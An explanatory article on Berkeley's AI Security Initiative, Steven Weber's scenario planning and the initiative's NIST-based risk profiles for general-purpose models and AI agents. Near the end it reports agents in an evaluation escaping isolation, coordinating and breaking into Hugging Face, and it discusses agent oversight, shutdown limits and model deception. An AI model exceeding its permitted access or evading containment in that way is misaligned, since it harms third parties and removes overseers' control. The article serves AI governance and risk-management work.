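# Steven Weber and the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

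## What is the AI Security Initiative, and who set it up?

The AI Security Initiative is a research programme on the security and governance of artificial intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. It belongs to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a research centre in the university's School of Information. AI security here means the protection of AI systems from attack and failure, together with AI's effects on the security of people and states. The initiative's researchers write reports and guidance for the companies and governments that build or use AI, and they sit on some of the bodies that draft AI standards. The initiative began around 2019 under Jessica Newman, a public policy researcher, while CLTC's founder, the political scientist Steven Weber, was its faculty director. (The engineer Steven Weber who directs a cybersecurity institute at Drexel University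 is a different person.)

### CLTC and Steven Weber

CLTC started with a gift from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private foundation in California. In November 2014 the foundation gave $45 million, split equally among Berkeley, MIT and Stanford, for new programmes on cybersecurity policy. In its announcement, it complained that government and industry had mostly worked separately on the immediate need to stop hackers and thieves, and said it wanted longer-term research. MIT planned to develop metrics and models, Stanford took on trust and the governance of networks, and Berkeley took on the range of paths that cybersecurity itself might take. Weber told the press that the new centre would first "map out what the cyber security problem itself will come to mean" in a few years' time, and would then start research across disciplines on the problem it had defined (Schaffhauser, 2014,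 *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy*).

Berkeley's $15 million from the Hewlett Foundation was general support over 60 months, according to the foundation's grant record, *UC Berkeley*. The plan was to bring in scholars from law, computer science, public policy and engineering as well as the School of Information. CLTC has dated its founding both to November 2014, the date of the gift, and to 2015, which is probably when work began.

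Weber studied international politics and the economics of technology before he turned to cybersecurity. He went to medical school at Stanford and then took a doctorate there in political science, according to *Steven Weber*, a profile from CITRIS, a University of California technology research centre. The consultancy Analysis Group's profile, also titled *Steven Weber*, lists the doctorate and a master's degree but no medical degree, so it is unclear whether he finished medical school. He advised the president of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development as a special consultant, and he directed Berkeley's Institute of International Studies from 2003 to 2009. In *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.-Soviet Arms Control* (1991), he argued that a specific form of tit for tat, which he called "enhanced contingent restraint", had led the superpowers to cooperate, according to Scholars Strategy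 Network's *Steven Weber*. *The Success of Open Source*, from the mid-2000s, is about how programmers who distribute their code freely can still build complex products together. He also advised more than a hundred companies and government bodies on scenario planning, which involves writing several plausible futures to test current decisions.

The end of Weber's time as CLTC's director is harder to date than the beginning. CLTC's February 2019 press release for *Cybersecurity Futures 2025* (2019) still named him as faculty director. He was also active at the centre in 2020, when CLTC's annual report listed a report on data sharing that he wrote with two colleagues and a *Harvard Business Review* article on risk communication that he wrote with Newman and others. In 2022 CLTC welcomed Andrew Reddie of the School of Information as its new faculty co-director, and CLTC's *2022 Annual Report*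 does not mention Weber. Reddie and his fellow co-director, Chris Hoofnagle, ended their terms in 2023, and Marti Hearst, the school's interim dean, succeeded them, according to CLTC's 2023 annual report, *An Eye on the Future*.

Weber therefore led CLTC from its founding until sometime after February 2019, and most likely until 2022 at the latest, a term of between four and eight years. A nine-year term, a figure readers may come across, would have lasted until late 2023 or beyond, which is hard to reconcile with the terms of Hoofnagle and Reddie. Old profiles may have added to the confusion, since an undated Scholars Strategy Network page still lists Weber as faculty director.

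### The launch under Jessica Newman

Newman, who has also published as Jessica Cussins and Jessica Cussins Newman, studied anthropology at Berkeley and public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. She worked on AI policy for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and joined CLTC as a research fellow. An early biography from the think tank foraus, *Jessica Cussins Newman*, describes her work at CLTC as digital governance and the security implications of AI, and does not mention the initiative. The OECD's later profile, *Jessica Cussins*, lists her as the initiative's leader. She later advised the OECD on AI risk and accountability and co-chaired a working group on AI for the president of the University of California, according to *Jessica Newman*, her profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

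The AI Security Initiative appears to have launched in 2018 or 2019, with 2019 better supported. CLTC's directors wrote in the 2023 annual report that they had launched it "five years ago". The report covers an event in Davos in January 2024, so they must have been writing in 2024, which puts the launch in 2019. Counting back from 2023 instead would give 2018. UC Berkeley's job advertisement *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, from early 2026, also gives 2019. The annual reports for 2020 and 2022 give no launch date.

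Newman appears to have built and run the programme. CLTC credited her with leading it as early as 2020, when she was still a research fellow, and called her its program director by 2022. Weber headed the centre where it started and probably had some part in the decision, but CLTC's annual reports for 2020, 2022 and 2023 do not credit him or anyone else with the idea.

Newman is no longer the director. Berkeley began reviewing applications for a successor in March 2026, and Nada Madkour now lists herself as director in her profile, *Nada Madkour*. She specializes in AI standards and documentation and had already worked on the initiative's guidance. CNAS still lists Newman as director, but its page appears to be out of date.

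The initiative's first agenda was close to international security. Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* describes a programme on how weaknesses in AI systems could lead to dangerous outcomes for global security, such as automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and new forms of warfare. This list combines two different problems. An attacker may exploit a flaw in someone else's AI system, for instance by feeding it inputs that make it fail, or may use a working system to attack people. By 2026 the emphasis had moved, and UC Berkeley now describes the initiative as a hub for "advancing AI risk management in the public interest", with research on how to anticipate, measure and evaluate the risks of AI, and guidance for developers, users and policymakers.

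### Early reports

The change had begun within about a year of the launch. Newman's *Toward AI Security: Global Aspirations for a More Resilient Future* came out in 2019. CNAS lists it among her publications, along with a paper on AI principles in the United States and China, and says comparing national AI strategies is one of her main interests.

Newman's 2020 report, *Decision Points in AI Governance*, addressed the more practical problem of how to apply AI principles. Companies, governments and international bodies had published many statements of such principles, but a commitment to fairness or transparency does not specify who inside an organisation has to do what, or at which stage of a project. Newman analysed 35 recent efforts to put principles into practice, and the report's subtitle refers to three case studies of attempts to "operationalize" them. CLTC reported that technology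 policy executives took an interest and that VentureBeat and two other outlets covered the report, but this does not show whether any organisation changed its practice as a result.

Will Hunt, a graduate student researcher, published *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* in the same year. He asked whether there is a "race to the bottom" in AI adoption, in which competitors cut back on safety because each fears falling behind. He interviewed experts and concentrated on aviation, where a failure can kill hundreds of people. Aviation is a hard test for the idea because the industry already has strict safety rules, so a finding about aircraft makers might not apply to companies that sell software with few such rules.

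The initiative also worked directly with state governments. In 2020 it began a year-long project with the California Department of Technology and the CITRIS Policy Lab, a University of California group that studies technology and society. The researchers looked at AI tools in state departments, including the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Department of Water Resources, to recommend statewide policy on how agencies should buy, introduce and monitor such tools. The Berkeley team later did a similar project on generative AI for Washington state, interviewing state employees about current and planned uses.

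Two reports from 2022 continued in the same direction. Thomas Gilbert and other researchers wrote about public policy for reinforcement learning, a method by which an AI system learns from rewards for its actions. Ifejesu Ogunleye, then a graduate student researcher at the initiative, recommended ways for people harmed by AI systems to seek redress. Judging by CLTC's summaries, neither report has much to do with cyberattacks or warfare.

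### Funding and the AI Policy Hub

The initiative began while Hewlett's founding grant to CLTC was still running. That grant was for general support, so it may well have paid for some of the initiative's first work. CLTC's other supporters in 2020 included Microsoft, Facebook and the Charles Koch Foundation, but their gifts went to the centre as a whole. The Hewlett Foundation gave CLTC another $300,000 in May 2023.

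Funding specifically for the initiative is easier to trace from July 2021. That month, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, recommended $25,000 for the initiative's work on AI standards, according to Good Ventures' grant page, *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*. Open Philanthropy added $20,000 for the same purpose in April 2022. In 2024 it recommended $200,000 for CLTC to develop risk management frameworks and analyse AI standards.

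These grants came with bigger ones to a separate organisation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for related work. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists the first at $300,000. Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 in the second round, and Good Ventures lists $713,000 for the third, in February 2024. Over the three rounds CLTC received $245,000 and the other organisation $1,223,000, about five times as much. It is unclear how much of the larger sum supported people at the AI Security Initiative, so adding the two together would probably overstate the AI Security Initiative's budget. The grants paid for work on standards, which Open Philanthropy began funding a year and a half before the main American framework for AI risk appeared.

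Fundraising is still a large part of the director's job. In its 2026 job advertisement, UC Berkeley expected the director to spend 20 per cent of their time on it and 25 per cent on original research.

The largest grant for a single activity went to the AI Policy Hub, a training programme that the initiative and the CITRIS Policy Lab launched in 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023) gives the amount as $600,000. Newman, who had worked for that institute, ran the hub with Brandie Nonnecke, who directed the CITRIS Policy Lab. Nonnecke said in CITRIS's launch announcement that the hub would strengthen interdisciplinary research on AI policy. Each year the hub took a group of Berkeley graduate students who were already researching AI. Faculty and staff mentored the students, who also met policymakers and presented their results at a public symposium.

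The first six fellows started in autumn 2022. Micah Carroll, a computer scientist, studied why recommender systems, which pick what users see next, might have an incentive to manipulate people if designers reward them for long-term engagement. Angela Jin worked on ways for defence lawyers to test the statistical software that prosecutors rely on in criminal cases. Cedric Whitney studied "algorithmic disgorgement", in which a company must remove what a model learned from certain data. Projects in the second group, also of six fellows, included work on deception by language models and on proofs that would let outsiders check that an AI system is fair and reliable. According to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, the programme had 18 fellows in three groups, with 11 faculty advisers.

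### The NIST framework

Most of the initiative's later guidance builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework divides the handling of AI risk into four functions, which Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) summarise in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for AI risk. Under "map", it identifies the risks of a system in the setting where people will use it. Under "measure", it tests and rates the system on the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The system should be safe, work accurately and consistently, withstand attacks and recover from failures, protect people's privacy, and treat them fairly by keeping harmful bias under control. It should also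 be "accountable and transparent", and people should be able to understand how it reaches its results and what they mean. Under "manage", it decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each risk. The functions break down into numbered steps. Under Map 1.5, for example, the organisation determines and documents how much risk it will tolerate, and under Manage 1.1 it decides whether development or release should go ahead. The framework is voluntary, and NIST cannot punish a company that ignores it.

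Newman and her colleague Anthony Barrett gave NIST comments while it was drafting the framework. CLTC wrote in 2022 that their input had strengthened the framework's support for human rights and its treatment of bias, and a year later it counted the framework among the regulations that the initiative's research had informed. Both are CLTC's judgments of its own work, and the framework is voluntary guidance rather than regulation. NIST wrote it for AI systems of every kind, so a developer of large language models has to work out what each step means in practice. From early 2023 the initiative's researchers began to supply that detail, first in a taxonomy of trustworthiness and then in profiles, which adapt the framework to one kind of AI system or use.

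## How did Weber think about long-term security, and did it shape the initiative?

Weber approached long-term security through scenario planning, which he also used in his advisory work. At CLTC, his scenario work led to the Cybersecurity Futures reports, with editions for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

### Scenario planning, step by step

Weber explained the method in a 2016 email interview with the Hewlett Foundation. The first step was to bring together scholars, practitioners and policy specialists to identify the "critical uncertainties", the forces of change that matter most and are hardest to foresee. He wanted people from many fields because he thought no single discipline could explain why the public starts to treat a problem as a security problem. He said most people at the time saw a stolen credit card number as an annoyance for someone else to deal with and pay for. If they came to see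 it as a threat to their security, governments and companies would consider quite different solutions.

Weber's team then combined the uncertain forces into several divergent accounts of the future. Each account needed a plot, by which Weber meant a chain of causes that its writers could defend with logic and evidence. He took the word from Walter Parkes, a screenwriter of the film *WarGames*, who distinguished the plot from the story that makes people care about it. The team therefore added short pieces of fiction to each plot, such as newspaper articles from the imagined year. These also gave readers events to watch for, since similar ones should begin to happen if the causes in the plot are really at work.

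The last step was to compare the futures and ask what would be true in all of them. A planner can test a decision in the same way. Suppose a hospital is considering giving one foreign supplier responsibility for all its network security. This may work well if the supplier's tools are far better than anyone else's, but badly if their governments block each other's technology. A contract that lets the hospital leave at short notice is useful in both futures, and the hospital can see this without knowing which is more likely.

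Weber looked ahead because he thought defenders who only responded to the last attack would always be behind. He told the Hewlett Foundation that attackers were already ahead in much of the field and that money alone would not change that. He disliked comparisons with the moon landing because nobody had been trying to stop the landing. He felt it was almost too late to deal with the first generation of internet-connected household and industrial devices, so funders might do better to prepare for what would follow once attackers had brought it down. He also hoped that early work would keep the internet from becoming mainly a military concern, which he thought would narrow everyone's idea of security.

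Weber insisted that scenarios were not predictions. Weber and Cooper (2016) introduced the first set to general readers in *It's the year 2020...how's your cybersecurity?*. In Government Technology's reprint, *It's the Year 2020 How's Your Cybersecurity*, they call precise forecasts about such complex issues impossible. This is sensible, but it makes the method hard to test, because no event can prove a scenario wrong if none is supposed to come true. The fairest test is probably whether the planners picked the forces that turned out to matter, and Weber later applied a similar test to his own work.

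### The 2020 and 2025 scenarios

CLTC released *Cybersecurity Futures 2020*, which Weber co-authored, at a forum in Washington at the end of April 2016. The university's announcement, *Cybersecurity report imagines threat scenarios* (2016), quotes him on the need to look ahead "systematically" to protect the values people care about where those values meet digital technology.

In one of the five scenarios, wearable devices read people's emotions from their hormone levels, heart rates, faces and voices, and criminals and hostile governments use the data for blackmail. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will emotions be hackable?*, presidential candidates might publish their emotional histories instead of their tax returns. In another, everyone expects thieves to steal their data, and anyone who wants protection has to arrange it for themselves. In a third, as the security company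 Bitdefender summarised it in *How will cybersecurity look like in 2020*, companies and criminals compete for data that the market has undervalued.

From the five scenarios, Weber and his colleagues drew ten conclusions that they expected to hold in any plausible future. Weber thought two stood out. The first was that cybersecurity would become the "master problem" of the internet era, comparable to climate change in the resources it would demand. The second was that securing data would matter more than securing devices or networks, because data that people can easily trade is worth stealing. Governments would then have to manage both legal and illegal markets for it. The first claim is too broad to check. The second is more specific, but it did not cover one way that criminals later found to make money from data.

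The next edition was larger. CLTC wrote four scenarios in 2017. In 2018 it took them to workshops in seven cities around the world with CNA, an American non-profit research organisation, and the World Economic Forum. HP and Qualcomm were the main sponsors. The results came out in February 2019 with short films and a guide to help leaders decide what to do now. Weber said in CLTC's press release that the workshops had helped show how attitudes were developing and diverging between regions. Dawn Thomas of CNA said participants increasingly felt that parts of the scenarios had already become real.

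Nick Merrill and Weber (2025) summarise all four scenarios in *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, a review for the World Economic Forum. In "Quantum leap", governments try and fail to stop the spread of quantum computers. In "The new wiggle room", a society measures everything so exactly that people lose the small ambiguities that make daily life easier, and they take on multiple digital identities to get them back. In "Barlow's revenge", some governments leave the internet to large technology firms while others turn it into a tool of the state.

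### "Trust Us"

The fourth scenario, "Trust Us", is the closest to the initiative's subject. Digital insecurity becomes so bad that the internet economy nearly collapses, and companies hand over their defence to SafetyNet, an AI-driven network that detects intrusions and patches vulnerabilities in real time. SafetyNet is highly secure, but its AI monitors users heavily, so cyberspace splits between people who accept this and people who stay on the old internet, which is more private but less secure.

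Dependence may be a harder problem than privacy, the more obvious worry. A system that patches flaws in real time works faster than people can review its changes, so customers would have to judge it mostly by whether breaches occur, and they could not detect a fault that way until an attacker found it. They would also have little reason to keep their own security staff, and after a few years without them, a company might find it very difficult to stop using SafetyNet. A SafetyNet failure could also affect every customer at once.

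Some of the scenario's assumptions look doubtful in 2026. In the scenario, SafetyNet seems to be reliable, and its drawbacks come from how well it watches. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that AI systems can behave badly even when nobody is attacking them, and that attackers can craft inputs to get the results they want. Attackers would therefore target a real SafetyNet too. AI is also no longer mainly a tool for defenders, if it ever was. Rescorla writes that existing models can mount sophisticated cyberattacks, so the insecurity that drives companies to SafetyNet might come from AI.

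The idea of a single protected zone has also held up poorly. Merrill and Weber wrote in 2025 that a shared global set of computing systems seemed "dead for now", and that they expected defences to become more fragmented. The scenario was better on delegation. The tensions they advised leaders to watch until 2030 included how to divide decisions between people and algorithms, and they asked whether people would still need to understand a system to trust it.

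### How well the scenarios held up

Merrill and Weber looked at the forces behind the four scenarios, without saying whether anything like SafetyNet had appeared. They gave themselves credit for expecting technology to advance in sudden jumps, as generative AI had since 2022, and governments to treat chips, AI and quantum research as national assets. They had underestimated how closely governments and companies would become entangled, and how far synthetic media would undermine trust in video evidence. They had also overlooked the movement of researchers between AI companies, which spreads knowledge and makes immigration rules part of technology policy.

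Merrill and Weber's worst miss was ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays. Ransomware grew because criminals found a better business model, renting their tools to other criminals, while the technology changed much less. Merrill and Weber called this an "ironic and unacceptable miss" and blamed it on focusing more on technologies than on economic incentives. The mistake is surprising for Weber, who had spent much of his career on the economics of technology. In 2016 he had expected criminals to steal data and sell it, but ransomware gangs could make money from data that was valuable only to its owner.

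Merrill and Weber were assessing their own work, and they were generous in counting some successes, since many people in 2018 expected governments to compete over AI and chips. But their list of failures is specific. The scenarios also missed COVID-19 and attacks through software suppliers, which the two said they could not have foreseen. CLTC responded quickly to the pandemic. In 2020, little more than a year after publishing the original scenarios, it wrote a new post-pandemic set for 2025, according to its annual report for that year.

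The series continued under other leaders. Andrew Reddie led the panel that opened *Cybersecurity Futures 2030* in San Francisco in September 2022, according to CLTC's 2022 annual report. In 2023 CLTC ran workshops for decision-makers from places including Dubai, Delhi, Kigali, Singapore and Washington, again with CNA and the World Economic Forum, and it published the findings that December. The World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity Futures 2030* (2023) has a section on regional differences and another on the strengths, weaknesses and objectives that readers should consider in their own planning. CLTC's annual reports for those two years do not mention Weber in connection with the project, so the centre was evidently able to use the method without him.

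### Weber's influence on the initiative

It is much harder to show that Weber's approach shaped the AI Security Initiative. He was CLTC's faculty director when the initiative began, and a director would normally have a say in a new programme. In 2020 he and Jessica Newman published an article in the *Harvard Business Review* with CLTC's Ann Cleaveland and the graduate student Grace Gordon, which came out of research on how digital platforms should tell users about privacy and security risks. The article shows that Weber and Newman worked together, but it was not about AI and it appeared after the initiative's launch. No source found so far shows that Weber drafted the initiative's agenda, though CLTC may have internal records of who did.

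The best evidence that Weber influenced the initiative indirectly comes from his successors. In CLTC's 2023 annual report, the directors wrote that the centre had been anticipating tools like ChatGPT "for years, in keeping with our future-oriented mission", and gave the initiative as their example. That mission dates from Weber's time, but the directors did not mention him. They were also writing after ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject, when any research centre would have wanted to say it had started early.

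The remaining case for Weber's influence is that the themes are similar. He was writing about AI and world politics at about the time the initiative started. In *The U.S. Versus China . . . Versus the Rest?* (2018), Weber suggested that the supposed AI arms race between the United States and China might matter less than their relations with everyone else. He and Gabriel Nicholas later put more weight on the rivalry itself, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Data, Rivalry and Government Power* (2019). He was also one of six co-authors of *What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics* (Stanton, Lung and colleagues, 2019), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Stanton and colleagues cited estimates that AI contributed about $2 trillion to the world economy and could add as much as $16 trillion by 2030, and wrote that countries were not investing or sharing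 in the gains equally.

This fits the initiative's early interest in global security, which CNAS still lists as the initiative's focus. But Newman had worked on AI policy before she came to Berkeley, and she was herself interested in comparing national AI strategies. Her background would explain the early agenda even if Weber had no influence on it.

The initiative's methods also differ from Weber's. For its early reports, Newman analysed existing efforts to apply AI principles and Will Hunt interviewed experts on aviation. CLTC's summaries of this work mention no scenarios. The later guidance builds on the NIST framework. Weber meant his scenarios to widen the range of futures that leaders considered, and he didn't say which was more likely. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs a narrower answer, especially if it has set a risk threshold in advance. The main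 belief the initiative shares with Weber is that institutions should prepare before a problem becomes urgent, which many people in AI policy also believe.

### Weber on Microsoft and AI

Weber's more recent writing on AI is about competition. In February 2026 he attacked Microsoft's sales methods in *New Technology, Same Story*, published in CPO Magazine. He argued that Microsoft was using its power over existing customers to push Copilot, an AI assistant that few of them wanted. He wrote that only 3.3 per cent of customers for its main office software were paying for Copilot. Microsoft had announced that it would end two standalone plans for file storage and sharing, so their users would have to move to bundles that included Copilot and cost five to ten times as much. Weber also cited the Australian government's lawsuit against Microsoft for hiding a cheaper plan without Copilot. He wrote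 that Microsoft had conceded the deception and offered refunds to nearly three million people.

Weber's case is stronger on prices than on competition. Customers who cannot easily change suppliers pay more for something they may not use. But he also wrote that Copilot subscribers were increasingly choosing ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which suggests bundling had not yet shut rivals out.

Microsoft had been warning about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. Weber conceded that this can be a real risk, but he thought the warnings were also convenient for Microsoft, because employees were avoiding its own product. An employer that bans unapproved tools gains some control over where its data goes, but it also gives more business to the supplier it has approved. "Trust Us" describes the same difficulty, with fear of attack leading companies to depend on one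 protector.

Weber has worked with and received research funding from technology firms including Google and Microsoft, according to his author page at CPO Magazine, which also lists him as a partner at Breakwater Strategy and an academic affiliate at Analysis Group. The Microsoft funding makes it harder to dismiss the article as a rival's complaint, but Google sells one of the products he said customers were choosing over Copilot.

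## How do the initiative's standards turn trustworthy AI into practice?

NIST lists "safe" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, but an engineer cannot tell from a word like that what to check before a release. Newman broke such words down into questions in her taxonomy. In the profiles, she, Barrett and others recommended steps, first for developers of the most capable models and later for people who build or use AI agents.

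### The taxonomy

*A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* (Newman, 2023) lists 150 properties of trustworthiness. CLTC published it on 26 January 2023, the day NIST released its framework. Newman spent about a year on it, using policy documents, interviews and an expert workshop in July 2022, according to a Knowledgespeak news item of the same title, which repeats CLTC's announcement.

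Newman sorted the properties by the stage of an AI system's life at which they matter. Jacob Eli Jimenez, who built an online learning guide to the taxonomy, counted the properties in each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | The team sets out the system's aims, assumptions and context | 61 |
| Collect and process data | The team gathers, cleans and documents data | 13 |
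| Build and use model | The team selects and trains a model | 14 |
| Verify and validate | The team tests and interprets the output | 14 |
| Deploy and use | The organisation pilots the system and checks that it complies with the law | 12 |
| Operate and monitor | The organisation runs the system and keeps assessing its effects | 21 |
| Use or impacted by | People use the system or live with its effects, and may seek remedies | 15 |

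Two-fifths of the taxonomy's 150 properties belong to the planning stage, before anyone has trained a model. A team that first consults the taxonomy when it has a finished model to test is already late for 88 of the properties.

Newman also sorted the properties by characteristic, using NIST's seven and adding an eighth for responsible practice and use. Claude Baudoin, a consultant active in technology standards, pictured the result as a grid of seven stages by eight characteristics, in which a cell often holds two to four properties and one holds 26. He was replying to Roza (2023), *NIST AI Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness*, a post on a Cloud Security Alliance forum. Each property comes with questions to ask and references to the matching parts of the NIST framework. Newman marked some properties as less relevant to systems that do not deal with people.

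Redress for people harmed by AI, the subject of Ogunleye's 2022 report, shows how an item on such a list can lead to a decision. It comes under the characteristic "accountable and transparent" and matters most in the last stage, when people live with a system's effects. A team might ask whether someone whom the system wrongly refuses a benefit can find out why, complain and get the decision changed. In the profile for general-purpose AI, Barrett and colleagues put redress under Manage 1.3 of the NIST framework, where an organisation plans its response to serious risks, and appeals under Govern 5.1, which covers feedback from people outside the development team. An agency that lacks either one can therefore see which part of its plan is missing.

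The report's drawback is its length. Baudoin thought it was important but "not for the faint of heart". A small company is unlikely to work through all 150 properties, and it could easily answer the simple questions and put off the hard ones.

### From a proposal to a profile

The profiles grew out of a gap that the initiative's researchers expected in the NIST framework. While drafting the framework, NIST was open to covering catastrophic risks, but it wanted guidance that developers could act on and had limited resources to write it. Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke (2022) therefore drafted some for NIST in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*.

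They required their guidance to be clear, affordable, compatible with existing standards and likely to stay useful for ten years. An organisation also had to be able to document that it had followed the guidance, even if nobody could yet measure the risk.

The paper's main guidance is that developers should look for uses and misuses beyond the ones they intended, include possible catastrophes when they assess a system's effects, check its effects on human rights, and report risks and incidents. For the human rights check, the authors wrote questions based on articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. To rate how bad an effect could be, they took a scale that NIST already used in information security and added factors that could lead to catastrophe. One was correlated failure, in which many important services rely on the same model and all fail together.

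A risk assessment usually starts from what a system is for, but other companies can build almost anything on a large language model. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues proposed that NIST write a separate profile for general-purpose AI, so that developers could deal with the underlying risks without knowing every final use. They expected most of the work to fall on the few organisations that develop the largest models, with little extra for companies that build applications on those models and none for developers of small, single-purpose systems. They also pointed out that a NIST profile did not have to be about one industry, since NIST already had one for ransomware.

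The Berkeley researchers wrote the profile themselves. Version 1.0 came out in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025, with funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For version 1.1, they added some recommendations from NIST's own generative AI profile, published in July 2024. They also wrote more about manipulation and deception by models, disruption to jobs, and the protection of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They hoped to update the profile about once a year, but version 1.1 appears to be the latest.

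### What developers should do

The profile is mainly for developers of the largest and most capable models. It covers both models that anyone can download and research models that never leave the company, because anyone with access to a model might misuse it. Barrett and colleagues also expect the profile to help evaluators, regulators and companies that build on these models.

The standards list nine minimum steps. A developer should review all of them whenever it decides whether to go ahead with a major investment, such as a large training run or a release (Manage 1.1).

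Responsibility for a risk should go to whoever has the information or ability to deal with it (Govern 2.1). Suppose a company builds a medical advice service on another firm's model. The model's developer can inspect the training data and test for dangerous capabilities, so it should do both and pass on what the company needs to know. The company knows its patients and how they will use the service, so it should assess those risks and report any serious flaws back to the developer. Without this rule, each could assume the other had done the checks.

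The developer should list the uses and misuses it can reasonably foresee (Map 1.1) and assess whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1). Red teams, which test a system by acting as attackers, should look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses (Measure 1.1). The developer should also track important risks that nobody can measure yet (Measure 3.2), since a company might otherwise manage only the risks it can measure.

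The remaining steps are to decide in advance which risks are unacceptable (Map 1.5), apply controls throughout the model's life (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4), and report risks to users, regulators and others (Govern 4.2).

As one control, Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers of the most advanced models increase the computing power used for training by no more than about three times at each step, and test the model before going further. This is because new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, and developers have more options if they notice them early.

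Barrett and colleagues also recommend that a developer planning to publish a leading model's weights first offer the model through a service it controls. The developer should publish the weights only after enough time has passed without serious harm, because it cannot shut down systems that other people build from their own copies. They cite Grok-1, a language model from xAI, as an example of staged release, but add that they do not know what safety tests xAI ran first. The testing matters more than the order of the release stages, but outsiders may be able to see only the order.

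Barrett and colleagues suggest three lines of defence within a company. The research team handles risks in its own work and reports to the chief executive, while a separate risk team and the internal auditors both report to the board. This way, the board can hear about a problem even if the researchers and the chief executive would prefer to go ahead.

### Trials and limits

The researchers tried their guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which had already been released, and rated how fully each step had been carried out for each model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*. They ran a similar trial of version 1.1 on newer models and published it separately as *Retrospective Test Use of Profile V1.1 Draft Guidance*.

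These trials are a useful but fairly easy test. They show that the people who wrote the steps can apply them to real models, but another company's staff might read the same steps differently. The trials also cannot show whether the guidance would have changed a decision, because the models had already been released.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that best practices in the field were still developing and that they relied partly on their own judgment. They also say that a company in a particular industry may need more guidance than they provide.

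They left most advice on AI agents for a later version. In January 2025 they thought the technology was too new for much practical advice, and they quoted Anthropic's warning that its model still had trouble scrolling and dragging on a computer screen. Waiting was reasonable at the time, but agents improved quickly.

### The profile for AI agents

Madkour, Newman and four colleagues published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. It follows the same four NIST functions as the earlier profile. The authors think guidance written for single models still mostly applies to agents but may not be enough, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

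Madkour and her co-authors argue that an agent's risks depend on its model, the tools and accounts it can use, and the other agents it works with. Two abilities that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and an agent that passes tests on its own may still contribute to harm in a group. They therefore want evaluators to test agents together under realistic conditions, including when time is short or part of the system fails. They also want evaluators to compare a group's results with those of single agents and, where possible, with those of people doing similar work.

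The profile has a scale of autonomy from L0, where a person controls everything, to L5, where the user only observes. Oversight should increase with autonomy. At the top two levels, an organisation needs an emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions that depend on the agent's role.

Madkour and her co-authors also divide the duties among model developers, vendors, business customers and users. If a retailer buys an agent to answer complaints and pay refunds, the vendor should assess the agent's security and explain its risks. The retailer should have the vendor disclose how autonomous the agent is, write safeguards into the contract, and give the agent access only to the accounts it needs. The retailer's staff should give the agent clear goals and read its approval requests carefully before agreeing. Reading the requests may be the hardest duty to keep up, since someone who approves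 hundreds of routine ones a day will probably stop reading them.

The authors partly allow for this by recommending three levels of oversight. Automated monitoring covers routine actions, people review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee handles the most serious cases. Organisations should report serious incidents to oversight bodies and add them to public databases. After a shutdown, they should find and fix the cause before restarting the agent.

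Some of these duties conflict with privacy. Detailed logs help investigators find out what an agent did, but they can also become surveillance of the people it deals with. The profile recommends recording only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting it and limiting how long it is kept. The profile is voluntary, although PPC Land describes several of its recommendations as mandatory.

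*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, an article published on Stanford Law School's site in March 2026, argues that the profile identifies real risks but proposes controls that depend on agents being easier to supervise than they are. The article still calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, and it also promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls.

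Madkour and her co-authors concede that agents can work too fast, and in too great a volume, for people to review everything. They also write that methods for measuring many of the risks are immature, that responsibility is harder to assign when several systems act together, and that experts disagree on how to classify agents. They add that managing agents costs more than managing general-purpose models, and that competition may lead companies to spend too little on it. Partly for these reasons, they suggest treating highly capable agents as untrusted and strictly limiting what those agents can access.

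Five months after the profile came out, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. The profile's advice to test agents in groups, and to stop them automatically when they exceed their permitted access, is clearly relevant, but it also relies on containment, which failed here. It is unclear whether OpenAI had followed any of the advice.

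California sued OpenAI over the break-in that November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). In 2022, Barrett and colleagues suggested that courts might expect developers to use NIST's guidance as part of taking due care. The case may give some idea of whether they were right, although a court could well give less weight to a university's profile than to NIST's own framework.

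### Who uses the guidance?

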